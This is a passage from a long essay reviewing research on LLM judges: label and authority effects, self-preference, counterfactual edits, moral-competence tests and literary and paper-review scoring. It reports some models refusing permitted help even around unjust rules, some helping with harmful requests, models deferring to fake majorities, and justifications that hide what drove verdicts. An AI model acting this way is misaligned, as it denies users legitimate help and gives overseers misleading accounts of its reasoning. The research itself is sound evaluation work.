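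Agreement fell in all four models when the author was labeled "a person from China". DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, had the largest overall drop, at 6.18 percent. On international politics, its agreement fell by 24.43 percent and Grok 2's by 14.22 percent. o3-mini's fell by only 2.64 percent, and Mistral's drop was not statistically significant. In the most extreme example, DeepSeek Reasoner scored a paragraph supporting Taiwan's sovereignty 0.85 when the author was labeled "a person" and 0 when the label was "a person from China". Its explanation for the 0 was that a Chinese author should be expected to support the One-China principle.

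This is an odd sort of deference, since the model wasn't treating the Chinese author as more or less of an expert. Germani and Spitale suggest that it adopted the view it expected the author to hold and then marked the text down for departing from that view. If so, the model judged whether the paragraph suited its author, although it had been asked whether it agreed with the paragraph. Grok 2's rating of a paragraph in favor of universal public healthcare similarly fell from 0.95 to 0 when the author became "a person from the USA". The study also suggests that developers may have trained the models to follow official positions on sensitive subjects, and the ratings alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

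In a statement from the University of Zurich, Spitale concluded that language models make "useful assistants, but never judges". The experiment supports a narrower recommendation to leave out the author's nationality when asking a model to rate a political argument.

Whether the label named a person or a language model made little difference here, and ratings stayed within one percentage point of the unlabeled ones. The label mattered far more when the subject was style. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals (2025) showed 556 people and 13 models passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial incident in many styles, along with versions written by GPT-4. The passages had no labels, correct labels or swapped labels. Both groups favored whatever carried the human label, and the models did so more strongly. In a second study, where 14 models judged one another's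 writing, the preference was 25.8 percentage points. Perhaps a model can judge a policy paragraph by comparing it with positions it already endorses, but has no similar basis for deciding which of two stylistic exercises is better.

### Labels that judges rarely mention

Marioriyad and colleagues tested six kinds of label on 100 pairs of answers to factual questions, from a collection called ELI5, and 100 pairs of stories, from LitBench. The labels gave the source (expert, human, language model or unknown), the date (1950 or 2025), or the author's age, gender, ethnicity or education. All were invented. Each pair went to the judge twice, with the labels the other way round the second time, and the study measured the shift

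P(judge picks the first text | labels a, b) − P(judge picks the first text | labels b, a).

If a judge picks the first story in 60 of 100 pairs when it is labeled "2025" and in 44 when it is labeled "1950", the shift is 16 points. The study also describes this shift as the share of verdicts that change, but that share may be larger, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the shift. The advantage of measuring the shift is that random changes should mostly cancel out too, though with only 100 pairs, a shift of a few points could still be chance.

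For the stories, three of the six kinds of label produced these shifts, in percentage points:

| Judge | 2025 over 1950 | Human over language model | Educated over uneducated | Justifications that mention education (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 16 | 8 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 7 | 19 | 3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 45 | 35 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 25 | 74 | 13 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 25 | 65 | 1.5 |
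| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 11 | 46 | 5.5 |

Older authors also did better than young ones. Gender and ethnicity had small, inconsistent effects. Marioriyad and colleagues report an average shift of about 18 points for the factual answers and 23 for the stories, although their individual figures for the stories average closer to 20 if all six kinds of label count equally.

The judges mentioned the label in 10 percent of their justifications for the factual answers and 2 percent for the stories. *The Silent Judge* (2025), an earlier version of the study, found that two models instead cited qualities such as clarity, fluency or completeness. A mention also did not show that the label had influenced the choice. On the factual questions, Qwen3 mentioned ethnicity in 46 percent of its justifications, yet its choices hardly changed. Reading the justifications would therefore not have revealed which labels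 affected the verdicts, a problem that also applies to models' explanations more generally.

All six judges are old by the standards of late 2026, so the sizes of these shifts are mostly of historical interest. Swapping the labels and comparing the choices is still a good way to test a newer judge.

### Ratings of news outlets

In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) investigated where a model's agreement with experts comes from. They gave six models the homepage text of 2,286 news sites and had them classify each outlet as reliable or unreliable, without defining those words. They compared the answers with ratings from NewsGuard, a company whose staff assess outlets on matters such as corrections and ownership, and, for 916 outlets, with ratings from a similar service, Media Bias/Fact Check.

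The models identified 85 to 97 percent of the outlets that NewsGuard considers unreliable. They did less well on reliable outlets, and GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick wrongly rejected about a third. The models often agreed with Media Bias/Fact Check more than 90 percent of the time on outlets of low or high credibility, but the models differed widely on the middle group.

Loru and colleagues argue that this agreement may rest on "lexical associations and statistical priors" instead of reasoning about the outlet. When they had each model list keywords for its verdicts, words such as "transparency" went with reliable outlets, and "conspiracy" or the names of American politicians went with unreliable ones. The models also misclassified reliable right-leaning outlets as unreliable more often than reliable centrist or left-leaning ones, perhaps because reliable conservative outlets share some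 vocabulary with conspiracy sites. One of the researchers later made the stronger claim in Scientific American that models correlate where humans judge.

The keywords are weak evidence for this, because they are also model output and a careful expert might have chosen many of the same words. The comparison with people doesn't help much either. Fifty participants in Rome assessed Italian outlets by choosing criteria and reading the homepage and up to two articles, and a set of Gemini agents followed the same steps. On the 27 outlets that both groups could assess, the people's verdicts were not meaningfully related to NewsGuard's. The agents caught every unreliable outlet, but they also rejected 77 percent of those that the people had rated reliable. The agents also gave much more weight than the people did to who owned the outlet, but these results don't establish that the people were reasoning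 and the agents were matching words.

Even if the claim about word associations is correct, it doesn't show that the verdicts are secondhand. A model that rejects a site because its homepage repeatedly mentions the "deep state" is responding to the page. Its judgment may be crude, but it would change if the page changed, so it counts as the model's own under the definition used here.

A smaller experiment in the same study bears more directly on secondhand verdicts, because the models received only an outlet's web address, in effect a name-only query. Gemini's F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, was 0.78 with the address alone and 0.86 with the homepage. GPT-4o mini scored 0.77 and 0.79. The models therefore achieved most of their agreement with NewsGuard without seeing the page.

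A vague memory of each outlet's reputation fits the results better than memorized ratings do. Media Bias/Fact Check publishes its ratings on the open web, so some of them are probably in the training text, but a model reciting NewsGuard's verdicts would not have rejected reliable conservative outlets so often. As with Wang and Zhou's short stories, similar scores with and without the text don't show whether the model used its memory or the text when it had both. A tester could find out with a label swap, putting one outlet's name on another outlet's homepage and checking whether the verdict followed the name or the page. Outlets founded after the model's knowledge cutoff would make another good test.

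### Authority and majority opinion

Earlier LLM judges were easily swayed by reports of what other people thought. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) added false claims that most people preferred the wrong answer, and the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1, then one of the strongest open models, dropped sharply. In its written reasoning, the model typically started with an independent assessment, then considered the supposed majority view, and gradually revised its criteria until they favored the majority's answer.

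Newer judges seem to resist this. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, compared two LLM judges from 2024 with five from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. They took 439 questions, each with a better and a worse answer, and added sentences such as "90% of people believe that Assistant B is better in this question", where B was the worse answer. In another test, they attributed the worse answer to a famous model and the better one to a weak model.

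To allow for ordinary variation between runs, Lukassen and colleagues use the measure

E = CR − RR,

where CR is the share of verdicts that stay the same when the prompt is repeated, and RR is the share that stay the same when the label is added. If 97 percent survive repetition and 85 percent survive the label (invented figures), the label accounts for about 12 percentage points of change. Lukassen's team called a judge biased only if the 95 percent confidence interval for E was entirely above 5 points.

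By this standard, neither the stated majority nor the famous name biased any of the five newer LLM judges. But the prompt told the judges to ignore the assistants' names, so the result for names partly measures how well they follow instructions. The result for majorities is more impressive because the prompt gave no such warning about them.

The same study tested eight *typed decision models*, most of them language models retrained to return a probability for each allowed answer without writing anything. These are much cheaper than LLM judges, and several did side with the supposed majority or the famous model. Writing an explanation before the verdict may help a judge resist the labels, though the retraining could also explain the difference. The labels mostly changed verdicts that the decision model had been unsure about. A clear difference in quality between two answers leaves less room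 for a label to matter, so the reassuring results for newer LLM judges may depend partly on how close the answers were.

Research papers often don't differ so clearly, and labels can still change their scores. In *When AI reviews science* (2026), crediting identical papers to a "lesser-known institution" lowered the average rating by 0.72 points, while crediting them to a "world-leading lab" raised it by 0.25.

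### Do judges prefer their own work?

Researchers have reported since 2023 that LLM judges favor their own text. This could be a kind of label effect, if the judge recognizes its own work. It could also have other causes, such as a strong judge's answers being better or a weak judge failing to notice that its own answer is wrong. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares how often a judge prefers its own wrong answer with how often it prefers a wrong answer by a similarly capable model, and counts only the excess as self-preference.

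Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had models judge work that contained none of their own wording. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each made 30 selections of 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 ready-made sentences. The models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence. Each model's choices were still distinctive enough that a simple classifier could identify which model had made a selection about half the time, compared with a tenth of the time by guessing.

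Without labels, seven of the ten models scored their own selections higher on average than other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 scored its own 1.09 points higher, but nearly every other judge also scored Kimi's selections highly. Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the severity of each judge, and left out two judges that gave almost everything the same few scores. The models' average preference for their own selections then fell to 0.003 points.

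They next paired selections that a judge had scored about equally and labeled each one "your own selection" or "another language model", truthfully in half of the cases and falsely in the other half. All ten judges favored the selections labeled as their own, which averaged about 4.9, compared with about 4.5 for those labeled as another model's. Who had really chosen the sentences hardly affected the scores. So recent models can still be swayed by a label that carries almost no information, at least when they score something as subjective as the ingredients of a story. But three of the four older models in Germani and Spitale's experiment agreed slightly less with a text when told that they had written it.

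Medical answers gave a different result. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and hiding the models' names changed this bias by only about 8 percent. The two results are compatible because a medical answer contains the model's own wording and its own views about treatment. A model that rates a certain drug as the best option will recommend it when writing and reward that recommendation when judging. That preference depends on the content, so it can be the model's own judgment in the sense used here, but it is still a problem if the judge is meant to catch the writer's mistakes.

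Familiarity could also affect the verdict. Text that resembles what a model has often seen is easier for it to predict, and some earlier studies proposed that judges reward this. Researchers usually measure predictability by *perplexity*, which is e raised to the power of the average loss L defined earlier and is low for predictable text. If judges do reward predictable text, the training collection can lead them to favor conventional writing even without a label or a remembered review.

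*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether familiarity explains self-preference by comparing texts that a judge found about equally predictable. In the most predictable quarter of texts, the self-preference measure was 1.48 on a coding benchmark and 1.03 on a health benchmark, where 1 means no self-preference. Familiarity therefore can't fully explain the self-preference on the coding benchmark, but hardly any remained on the health benchmark.

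### How much weight does a label deserve?

A source's record is evidence, so not every label effect is a fault. Most people would trust a hospital's page about drug doses over an anonymous forum post, and rightly, because they can't check the doses themselves. Search systems that use language models need to make the same distinction. *AuthorityBench* (2026) found that models reliably gave government and university sites high scores for authority but overrated sites with little authority. Its standard for most of this was PageRank, which scores a site by the links it receives from other sites and so partly measures popularity.

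A label should matter less as the judge gets better at assessing the content. If the judge can tell everything relevant about a text's quality by reading it, then

P(good | content, source) = P(good | content),

and the source adds nothing. Knowing that a famous mathematician wrote a proof is useful to someone who can't follow it, and nearly useless to someone who has checked every line. The date labels in the experiment by Marioriyad and colleagues are a good example of how this depends on the task. A judge that can't verify a scientific explanation has some reason to suspect one from 1950. It has much less reason to mark down a short story for its age.

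Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, tested how much models defer to people with different levels of expertise. They gave 11 fairly small models multiple-choice questions in mathematics, law and medicine, and added a line saying which answer a certain person favored. For medicine, that person ranged from a first-year student to a board-certified physician. The models generally deferred more to people of higher rank, whether the endorsed answer was right or wrong. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 54.3 percent of one set of medical questions correctly on its own. Its accuracy rose by 38.1 percentage points when a physician endorsed the right answer and fell by 35.6 when a physician endorsed a wrong one.

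A sensible reader would defer more to physicians than to students. Suppose a physician is right 80 percent of the time on questions with four options, with errors spread evenly over the other three. The physician is then 0.8 / (0.2 / 3) = 12 times as likely to endorse an answer if it is right as if it is wrong. For a student who is guessing, the ratio is 0.25 / 0.25 = 1, and the model should ignore the endorsement. Now suppose a model assigns 90 percent probability to answer A and 5 percent to B, and the physician endorses B. The probability of B should rise to about 39 percent and that of A should fall to about 58 percent. The model should become much less certain but stay with A. If it switches to B, it is giving the physician too much weight. This calculation assumes that the physician and the model err independently. If both learned the same error from the same textbook, the endorsement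 deserves less weight, for the reason Goldman gave about followers.

Mammen and colleagues were surprised that the models were most easily swayed in mathematics, where the answers are the most objective. But the models were bad at these questions, getting 18 to 36 percent right without help. The team read the probabilities of the options directly, without letting the models write out a solution, so even the reasoning models presumably had little chance to work anything out. A model that can't solve a problem should listen to a professor, but the same result would be much more worrying in a model that could solve it.

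The cleanest way to measure excessive weight is to use a label that the judge has no reason to trust. The tester could explain in the prompt that a coin flip decided which story got a famous author's name. Any remaining preference for the famous name would then be unjustified, whatever the author's real record. The tester should also include a label that seems irrelevant, since any extra sentence can change a verdict. Lukassen and colleagues used "software engineer" for this purpose. In a third version of the prompt, the tester could give the source's actual record, such as 16 correct answers out of 20, and compare the model's change of mind with the calculation above.

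Even a justified amount of deference can make a judge less useful. If the physician's mistakes are spread evenly over easy and hard questions, the DeepSeek model's figures imply that the endorsements would raise its accuracy as long as the physician was right more than about 48 percent of the time. With a physician who was right 80 percent of the time, the model's accuracy would rise from 54 percent to about 78 percent. That is still slightly worse than the physician alone, so a hospital that already had the physician's answer would gain very little from asking the model for a second opinion.

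## Does the verdict change when the thing being judged changes?

A label swap tests whether a verdict moves when only the discourse changes. A *counterfactual edit* tests the other half of the definition, which is whether the verdict moves when the content changes. The tester edits the content so that the right verdict changes, but keeps the item looking like one the model has seen many times.

Psychologists have long asked people about Heinz, whose wife is dying. A druggist charges $2,000 for a drug that could save her, and Heinz can raise only about $1,000. In the usual version, the druggist refuses to lower the price or wait for the rest, and the question is whether Heinz should steal the drug. If a tester changes one sentence so that the druggist agrees to take $1,000 now and the rest later, Heinz no longer has any reason to steal. A model that still weighs the value of a life against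 the right to property is answering the usual version instead of the one in the prompt.

Using a famous example makes a label swap harder but helps with a counterfactual edit. The familiar wording brings up whatever the model learned about the original, and the edit makes that answer wrong. Moore and Gottlieb's *Moral evaluations*, a teaching page on testing models, illustrates this with two chess positions that look almost the same but differ in the placement of one pawn, which completely changes the tactics. A player who judged by the board's general look would treat them alike.

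### Familiar tasks with different rules

Counterfactual tests became well known through research on reasoning. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, wrote a task as

y = f_w(x),

where x is the question, y the answer and w the set of rules that people normally take for granted. Most tests change x. Wu and colleagues changed w in 11 kinds of task. In ordinary arithmetic, for example, 35 + 46 is 81, but in base 9 the same digits add up to 82. They also swapped the starting squares of the knights and bishops in chess, and invented a version of the programming language Python that counts from one instead of zero.

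A model might fail such a task because it didn't understand the new rules. Each task therefore came with a much easier comprehension check, such as asking which number follows 18 in base 9 (the answer is 20). GPT-4 usually passed these checks. Like three other models of the time, it beat chance on most of the altered tasks but did consistently worse than on the familiar versions. The models added better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in writing about computers, than in bases 9 and 11.

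In a task close to making a judgment, the models read a set of premises and decided whether a conclusion followed. They were right more often when the correct answer matched their belief about whether the conclusion was true in the real world. So to some extent they judged the argument by whether they already believed its conclusion.

These scores are out of date. Reasoning models of 2026 write out long workings before they answer, and they should have no trouble with two-digit sums in base 9. But the method still has two problems: the altered task may be harder, or it may not be new to the model. Wu and colleagues give the example of naming a note from a well-known tune in an unusual key. A musician may recall the note in the usual key and then transpose it, which takes two steps instead of one. A model could similarly recall the standard verdict on Heinz and then correct it for the edit.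 That verdict would be partly the model's own, and it might be right when the edit is obvious and wrong when it is subtle.

### The facsimile problem

Haas, Bridgers and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities applied this concern to ethics in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Nature, February 2026). Their paper describes the *facsimile problem* mentioned earlier. Nobody can tell from a chatbot's advice alone whether the chatbot reasoned or repeated something, as Tech Edition puts it in *Google proposes a new method to test whether AI understands ethics*.

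The philosopher Joshua May, one of the team, explained the underlying distinction to UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news site. *Moral performance* is producing morally appropriate answers, and *moral competence* is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Moral competence requires more than own judgment as defined earlier. A model that condemned every act committed on a Tuesday would be using its own judgment, but it would lack moral competence because the day of the week is not morally relevant.

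May wants adversarial questions, which the models haven't seen before and would get wrong by guessing. In the team's example, a married man is infertile, and his father donates sperm so that the man's wife can have a child. Genetically, the child will be the husband's half-sibling. Described like that, the case sounds like incest, and a model will have read a lot of text condemning incest.

But the usual reasons for condemning incest don't apply. Nobody has sex with a relative. The wife and her father-in-law aren't related by blood, so the child faces no added risk from inbreeding. If all three adults knowingly and freely agree, nobody has abused their power or betrayed a spouse. A model that rejects the donation is probably reacting to its resemblance to incest.

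A model could still object for good reasons. For example, the son might find it hard to refuse his father, or the family might plan to hide the truth from the child. So the tester can't treat every answer of "wrong" as a failure, and needs to find out which facts the verdict depends on.

Avoiding the incest mistake rules out one shortcut, but a model that approved of everything would avoid it too. Confirming competence takes further tests in which the verdict should change. May and his co-authors propose varying the details of each question, both morally relevant and irrelevant. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if it protects a surprise party, whereas the day of the week should make no difference. They would also vary the format, because researchers have found models giving opposite answers to the same question in multiple-choice and short free-response form.

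Moore and Gottlieb's page gives two contrasting versions of the sperm-donation case. In one, the father-in-law insists on sexual intercourse and asks the wife to hide it from her husband. In the other, he donates through a licensed clinic, with full disclosure and everyone's consent. Most people would expect a competent judge to judge these differently, but they differ in sex, secrecy and consent, so a model could get both right by reacting to the word "clinic". A third version, in which the wife and father-in-law keep a clinic donation secret, would be more informative. If deception counts against an act in the model's judgment, its verdict should be harsher here than for the open donation, even though the medical procedure is identical.

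Adversarial questions also become less useful once they are published. The sperm-donation case is now public, along with an explanation of the right way to think about it. A model trained on text from after February 2026 may have learned both, so its good answer could be a facsimile too.

### Moral cases without signposts

The case of Heinz makes it fairly clear what matters. An early version of *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) lists five ways such cases help readers identify what is relevant. The writers include the facts that matter and leave out distractions such as the weather. They use loaded verbs like "steal" and "save", and frame the case as a dilemma that ends with a question. Readers also assume that anything a short text mentions must be relevant. According to *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar), evaluations have focused mainly on whether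 models match human judgments of curated cases like these.

The published study, *Discerning What Matters* (2026), compares two sets of 12 cases. The first came from earlier research papers and included Heinz. The second came from an unpublished collection of everyday narratives. Kilov's team removed morally loaded language from these narratives, and the important facts were mixed in with irrelevant ones. Six models and some members of the public read each case. They listed its morally relevant features, weighted them, gave reasons, reached a conclusion and said what else they would want to know. About 590 raters per experiment then compared pairs of answers without knowing who had written them.

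The team turned these choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which

P(raters prefer i to j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(βᵢ − βⱼ)),

and β is 0 for the human answers. On the published cases, GPT-4o had a β of 0.33 for identifying the relevant features, so raters would prefer its list to a person's about 58 percent of the time. No model did significantly worse than people on any of the five tasks. On the new cases, three of the six did worse at identifying the features. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 0.14 to −0.35, which takes it from about 53 percent to 41 percent. The other three were no better or worse than people, and all six held their own at giving reasons and drawing conclusions.

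The new cases were absent from the training text, so the models couldn't rely on memorized answers, but they also lacked signposts. Either difference could have caused the drop. Showing the same new cases with and without signposts would have separated the two. The human standard was also unusually high, because the team chose the best of several human answers to each case but always took a model's first. Professional philosophers, whose answers went through a similar selection, did no better than the public in the second experiment. Moral training may not help with everyday cases, or the raters may have been responding mostly to style.

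A larger follow-up with newer models found no such weakness. Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, had GPT-5.4 generate 4,532 short cases and selected 1,000 that covered a wide range of moral concerns and social settings. They then added an unrelated emotional or neutral story, irrelevant details within the case, or an old chat on another subject, none of which should matter. Eight models from 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, listed the relevant features with and without these additions.

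The team converted each feature to a vector and found its closest match in the other list, using the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. They averaged these cosines to measure how alike the lists were. Lists for unrelated cases averaged 0.61, and lists for the same case with and without noise averaged 0.80 to 0.86, depending on the model. The noise often changed how many features a model listed, but apparently not what they were about. A much smaller and older model, with half a billion parameters, dropped to around 0.61 or below in several conditions, so the measure can detect a severe failure.

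This is the reverse of a counterfactual edit, because the right answer stays the same and a good judge's answer should too. Kilov's team point out that a model giving the same generic list for every case would pass perfectly. The averages could also hide a serious mistake. Suppose the noisy list matches nine of ten original features at 0.9 but loses the tenth, the husband's consent, for which the closest match is 0.6. The average is still 0.87.

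Seth Lazar, who worked on both studies, writes in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* that the 12-case experiment was too small. On the larger test, he thinks moral sensitivity in short texts "basically seems solved", though he acknowledges that the test may be too weak to establish this. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026), from the same group, argues that poor scores on another large benchmark were partly due to the wording and coverage of its marking criteria. The paper leaves open whether the models reach their judgments for the right sort of reasons.

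### When the case gets better or worse by degrees

Lazar's essay describes two further projects that come closer to answering that question, because both change the content in ways that should change the verdict.

*Incoherent Values?*, by Lazar, Elena Ajayi and Angelica Chowdhury, used 100 "ladders" of seven statements, each describing a somewhat better outcome than the one below. A ladder might run from curing one patient to curing a million. Models compared every rung with 30 unrelated statements, choosing 20 times for each pair. A coherent model should choose a rung more often the higher it is on the ladder. A base model, which had pretraining but no post-training, scored 10 percent for coherence. The best models scored between 70 and 80 percent.

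The models also ranked the rungs of a ladder correctly about 97 percent of the time when they compared them with one another. This works like Wu's comprehension check, since the models evidently detected the edits and their direction. But their choices between a rung and something else didn't always reflect those edits. Chance may explain some of the reversals, because a share near 50 percent from 20 choices has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. Lazar suggests that the models were more coherent on subjects close to their alignment training. If so, a model could respond sensibly to edits on familiar moral subjects and erratically elsewhere.

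The other project, *Blind Refusal*, by Lazar, Cameron Pattison and Lorenzo Manuali, tested how models respond to users who want help getting around a rule. Some of the rules were unjust, illegitimate or absurd, and helping users get around them would have harmed nobody. In control cases, the model would have been right to refuse. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate in all conditions. Grok was just as undiscriminating, but it erred toward helping, even with many of the harmful requests. Claude and Gemini told the cases apart better, though they too sometimes deferred too much to bad rules.

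A refusal rate that hardly changes with the content suggests a fixed response, but it isn't evidence that the model borrowed an opinion about the particular rule. Lazar attributes this pattern to post-training, not to a limit on what the models can understand. Testing only the bad rules would have made Grok look like a good judge of when to help, while testing only the control cases would have made the GPT models look like good judges of when to refuse.

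### Damaging famous prose

Literary quality is harder to edit than a moral case, because no single sentence decides whether a novel is good. In the short-story experiment described earlier, Wang and Zhou varied how much of a story the model could see. Moëll (2026), in *What is Good?*, instead damaged the writing. He rewrote passages by Toni Morrison, Gabriel García Márquez, Virginia Woolf, F. Scott Fitzgerald and George Orwell, each in six ways. The reasoning model DeepSeek R1 then scored the originals and the rewrites out of 10, in five separate runs.

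| Change to the passage | Average fall in score |
|---|---|
| Simpler vocabulary | 0.41 |
| Less imagery | 0.56 |
| Uniform rhythm | 1.99 |
| Generic voice | 2.34 |
| Simpler, broken-up sentence structure | 2.78 |
| All of these together | 5.64 |

The originals had scored 9 or 10, and removing everything at once brought them down to between 2 and 5. The individual falls add up to about 8.1, more than the combined fall of 5.64, probably because a passage that has already dropped to 4 can't fall much further.

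The averages don't show how much the results differ between writers. Woolf's passage from *Mrs Dalloway* lost 5.7 points when it was rewritten in a generic voice, while Orwell's from *1984* lost only 0.4. Fitzgerald's lost 6.2 when its sentences were broken up. These differences don't look like a flat penalty for altering a classic. They are at least plausible, since many readers would say that Woolf's passage depends more on its narrating voice than Orwell's plain prose does.

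Recognition makes the result less clear. In another part of the study, DeepSeek R1 scored 30 texts, from literary novels to anonymous forum posts. Its written reasoning named the author or work for six of them, including four of the five literary passages. Those four averaged 9.5, while the one it didn't name, from James Baldwin's *Giovanni's Room*, scored 8. But that is only one text, and it may have scored lower for other reasons. A model can also recognize a passage without mentioning it.

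The damage made the passages both worse and harder to recognize. Morrison's *Beloved* opens with "124 was spiteful", which the version with simpler vocabulary changed to "124 was mean". Anyone who knows the novel could still identify it from the house number. The fully stripped version begins "The house was bad. It had bad feelings", and hardly anyone would connect that with Morrison. A model that scored entirely by reputation could therefore produce much the same pattern, with a small fall for the first change and a large one for the second. Even Orwell's 0.4 might reflect details of plot or setting that made the novel recognizable in any style.

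Moëll argues that a model scoring passages only by matching them to famous works would have kept its scores high, so the falls are evidence against pure reputation. This argument holds only for the versions that the model could still identify. He also tried new passages in the style of the five literary authors from the 30-text set, which averaged 7.8 against 9.3 for the originals. But as he says, an imitation of Morrison is probably worse than Morrison's own writing, so that gap could reflect quality rather than reputation.

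Moëll made the rewrites by hand and had no human readers score them, so nobody knows whether people would have taken off as many points. The model is also old. In a single run, another reasoning model, QwQ, also took off the fewest points for vocabulary, but it took off more for a generic voice (4.5 points) than for all the changes together (3.8), and one of the voice scores was missing. A repeat with current models should include good unpublished stories. They have no reputation, so any fall in their scores has to come from the text.

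### Crossing content with label

With an unpublished story, the tester can also measure the effects of content and reputation in the same experiment. The tester writes a strong version and a weak one, whose ending might contradict the plot, and shows the model each version under a famous writer's name and under an unknown name. Each combination gets a fresh session. The scores below are invented.

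| | Famous name | Unknown name |
|---|---|---|
| Strong version | 8.5 | 7.5 |
| Weak version | 7.0 | 4.5 |

The *content effect* is the average difference between the strong and weak versions:

[(8.5 − 7.0) + (7.5 − 4.5)] / 2 = (1.5 + 3.0) / 2 = 2.25.

The *label effect* is the average difference between the famous and unknown names:

[(8.5 − 7.5) + (7.0 − 4.5)] / 2 = (1.0 + 2.5) / 2 = 1.75.

These averages suggest that the writing affects the model's score somewhat more than the name does. But the strong story scores 3.0 points higher than the weak one under the unknown name, and only 1.5 points higher under the famous one. The difference between those figures, also 1.5, is the *interaction*. The famous name halves the effect of the content, and it raises the weak story's score most. An editor who used this model to screen submissions would get a fairly good reading of unknown writers, but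 would tend to miss bad work by established ones. Swapping the names on the strong version alone would have shown a one-point effect without revealing the interaction.

The interaction could instead be a ceiling effect. If the model rarely gives more than 9, a famous name can't raise the strong story's score by much. Asking the model to choose between pairs of stories would help test this, since a preference isn't capped in the same way as a score. Starting with a strong version that scores about 6 would also help.

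Estimating an interaction also takes more data than estimating an average effect. If σ is the standard deviation of the score from one run to the next and each combination gets n independent runs, the standard error is σ/√n for the content and label effects but 2σ/√n for the interaction. Moëll's scores varied by about 0.33 between runs. With five runs per combination, the standard errors are roughly 0.15 and 0.30, small enough to detect an interaction of 1.5. But repeated runs only show how the model treats this one story. Supporting a claim about its judgment of fiction would take many stories and several ways of making them worse.

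The weak version also has to be weak in the intended way. Edits tend to leave traces, such as an abrupt change of style, and a model may lower a story's score because of those traces rather than the ruined ending. Even very small edits have side effects. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) uses 73 pairs of phrases, such as lying "to save innocent lives" and lying "to save your public face", and in about a third of the pairs the two versions differ in length by at least one token. For comparison, the study also includes pairs of neutral sentences about things like the weather. For a story, the tester could add a third version with an edit of the same size that shouldn't affect its quality, and subtract any change in score that this edit causes.

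An edited item may also be so odd that the model takes it for a mistake. If the druggist has agreed to wait for his money, hardly anyone would ask whether Heinz should steal the drug. A model might reasonably assume that the user misremembered the dilemma and answer the question it thought the user meant. Asking afterwards whether the druggist had agreed to wait would show whether the model noticed the change, but not why it ignored it. A more natural edit, such as making the drug useless for the wife's illness, would leave a question that someone might plausibly ask.

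Passing this test shows only that a model responds to the feature the tester changed. A model that changes its verdict because of the druggist's offer may still ignore the fact that the drug doesn't work, and one that marks down a contradictory ending may still give full marks to lifeless dialogue if the author is famous.

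## When a model reviews a research paper, does it remember how the paper was received?

A model's memory of how a work was received is easier to test with research papers than with stories or moral cases, because a conference accepts or rejects a paper on a known date, which the tester can compare with the model's knowledge cutoff. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, posts its submissions, reviews and decisions online, including those for rejected papers. Each year it has thousands of submissions under review, and a model can't have learned their outcomes because the decisions haven't been made yet.

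The decisions are partly luck, which gives the tester another clue. In 2014 and 2021, the conference NeurIPS had two committees judge some of the same papers. Roughly half of the papers that one committee accepted would not have got past the other. Konan, Liu and Liu (2026), in *PaperScorer*, used this result to estimate how well anyone could predict a decision from the paper alone. If a randomly chosen committee would accept a paper with probability p, two committees disagree about it with probability

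2p(1 − p).

NeurIPS had an acceptance rate of about 26 percent and a disagreement rate of about 23 percent. If we assume a shape for the distribution of p, we can use these two figures to estimate how much p varies between papers. On a set with equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers, even a perfect reader would then predict only about 80 percent of the decisions. A model that remembered the decisions could do better, because it would also know the outcomes that depended on luck. The estimate is rough, but a score far above 80 percent would be reason to suspect that the model remembered the decisions.

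### Does the model remember the decision?

GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.1-Pro scored much lower. Konan and colleagues gave them anonymized papers from two collections, each half accepted and half rejected, and neither model predicted more than 69 percent of the decisions correctly. One collection came from ICLR and the other from the preprint server arXiv, where the team inferred that a paper had been rejected if it used a conference's template but never appeared in that conference's proceedings.

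Memory could still have helped GPT-5.5 a little, since its training text ran to December 2025, after the ICLR decisions for 2025 came out. The team therefore asked it about 200 papers from each collection, using five cues to find out whether it remembered the decision:

- the title alone
- the title and abstract
- a multiple-choice question, with "accept", "reject" and a distractor
- the first sentence after the abstract
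- a prompt phrased as if the model could look up the venue and outcome

A sixth cue tested memory of the text by asking the model to continue the abstract from the title.

GPT-5.5 claimed to remember more decisions from before its cutoff than from after it. Given only the title, it claimed to remember the decision for 30 percent of the 2025 ICLR papers and 7 percent of the 2026 ones. Gemini-3.1-Pro, whose cutoff was January 2025, claimed to remember at most 4 percent of the ICLR papers from either year under any cue, or one paper in this small sample. It claimed to remember up to 30 percent of the arXiv papers from 2024, but there were only 20 of those.

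When GPT-5.5 claimed to remember a decision, it was right 50 to 73 percent of the time, depending on the cue. It answered "accept" for 65 percent of the ICLR papers it claimed to remember. To correct for this, the team averaged GPT-5.5's accuracy on accepted papers and on rejected ones, so that always answering "accept" would score 50 percent. It scored 44 percent, no better than guessing.

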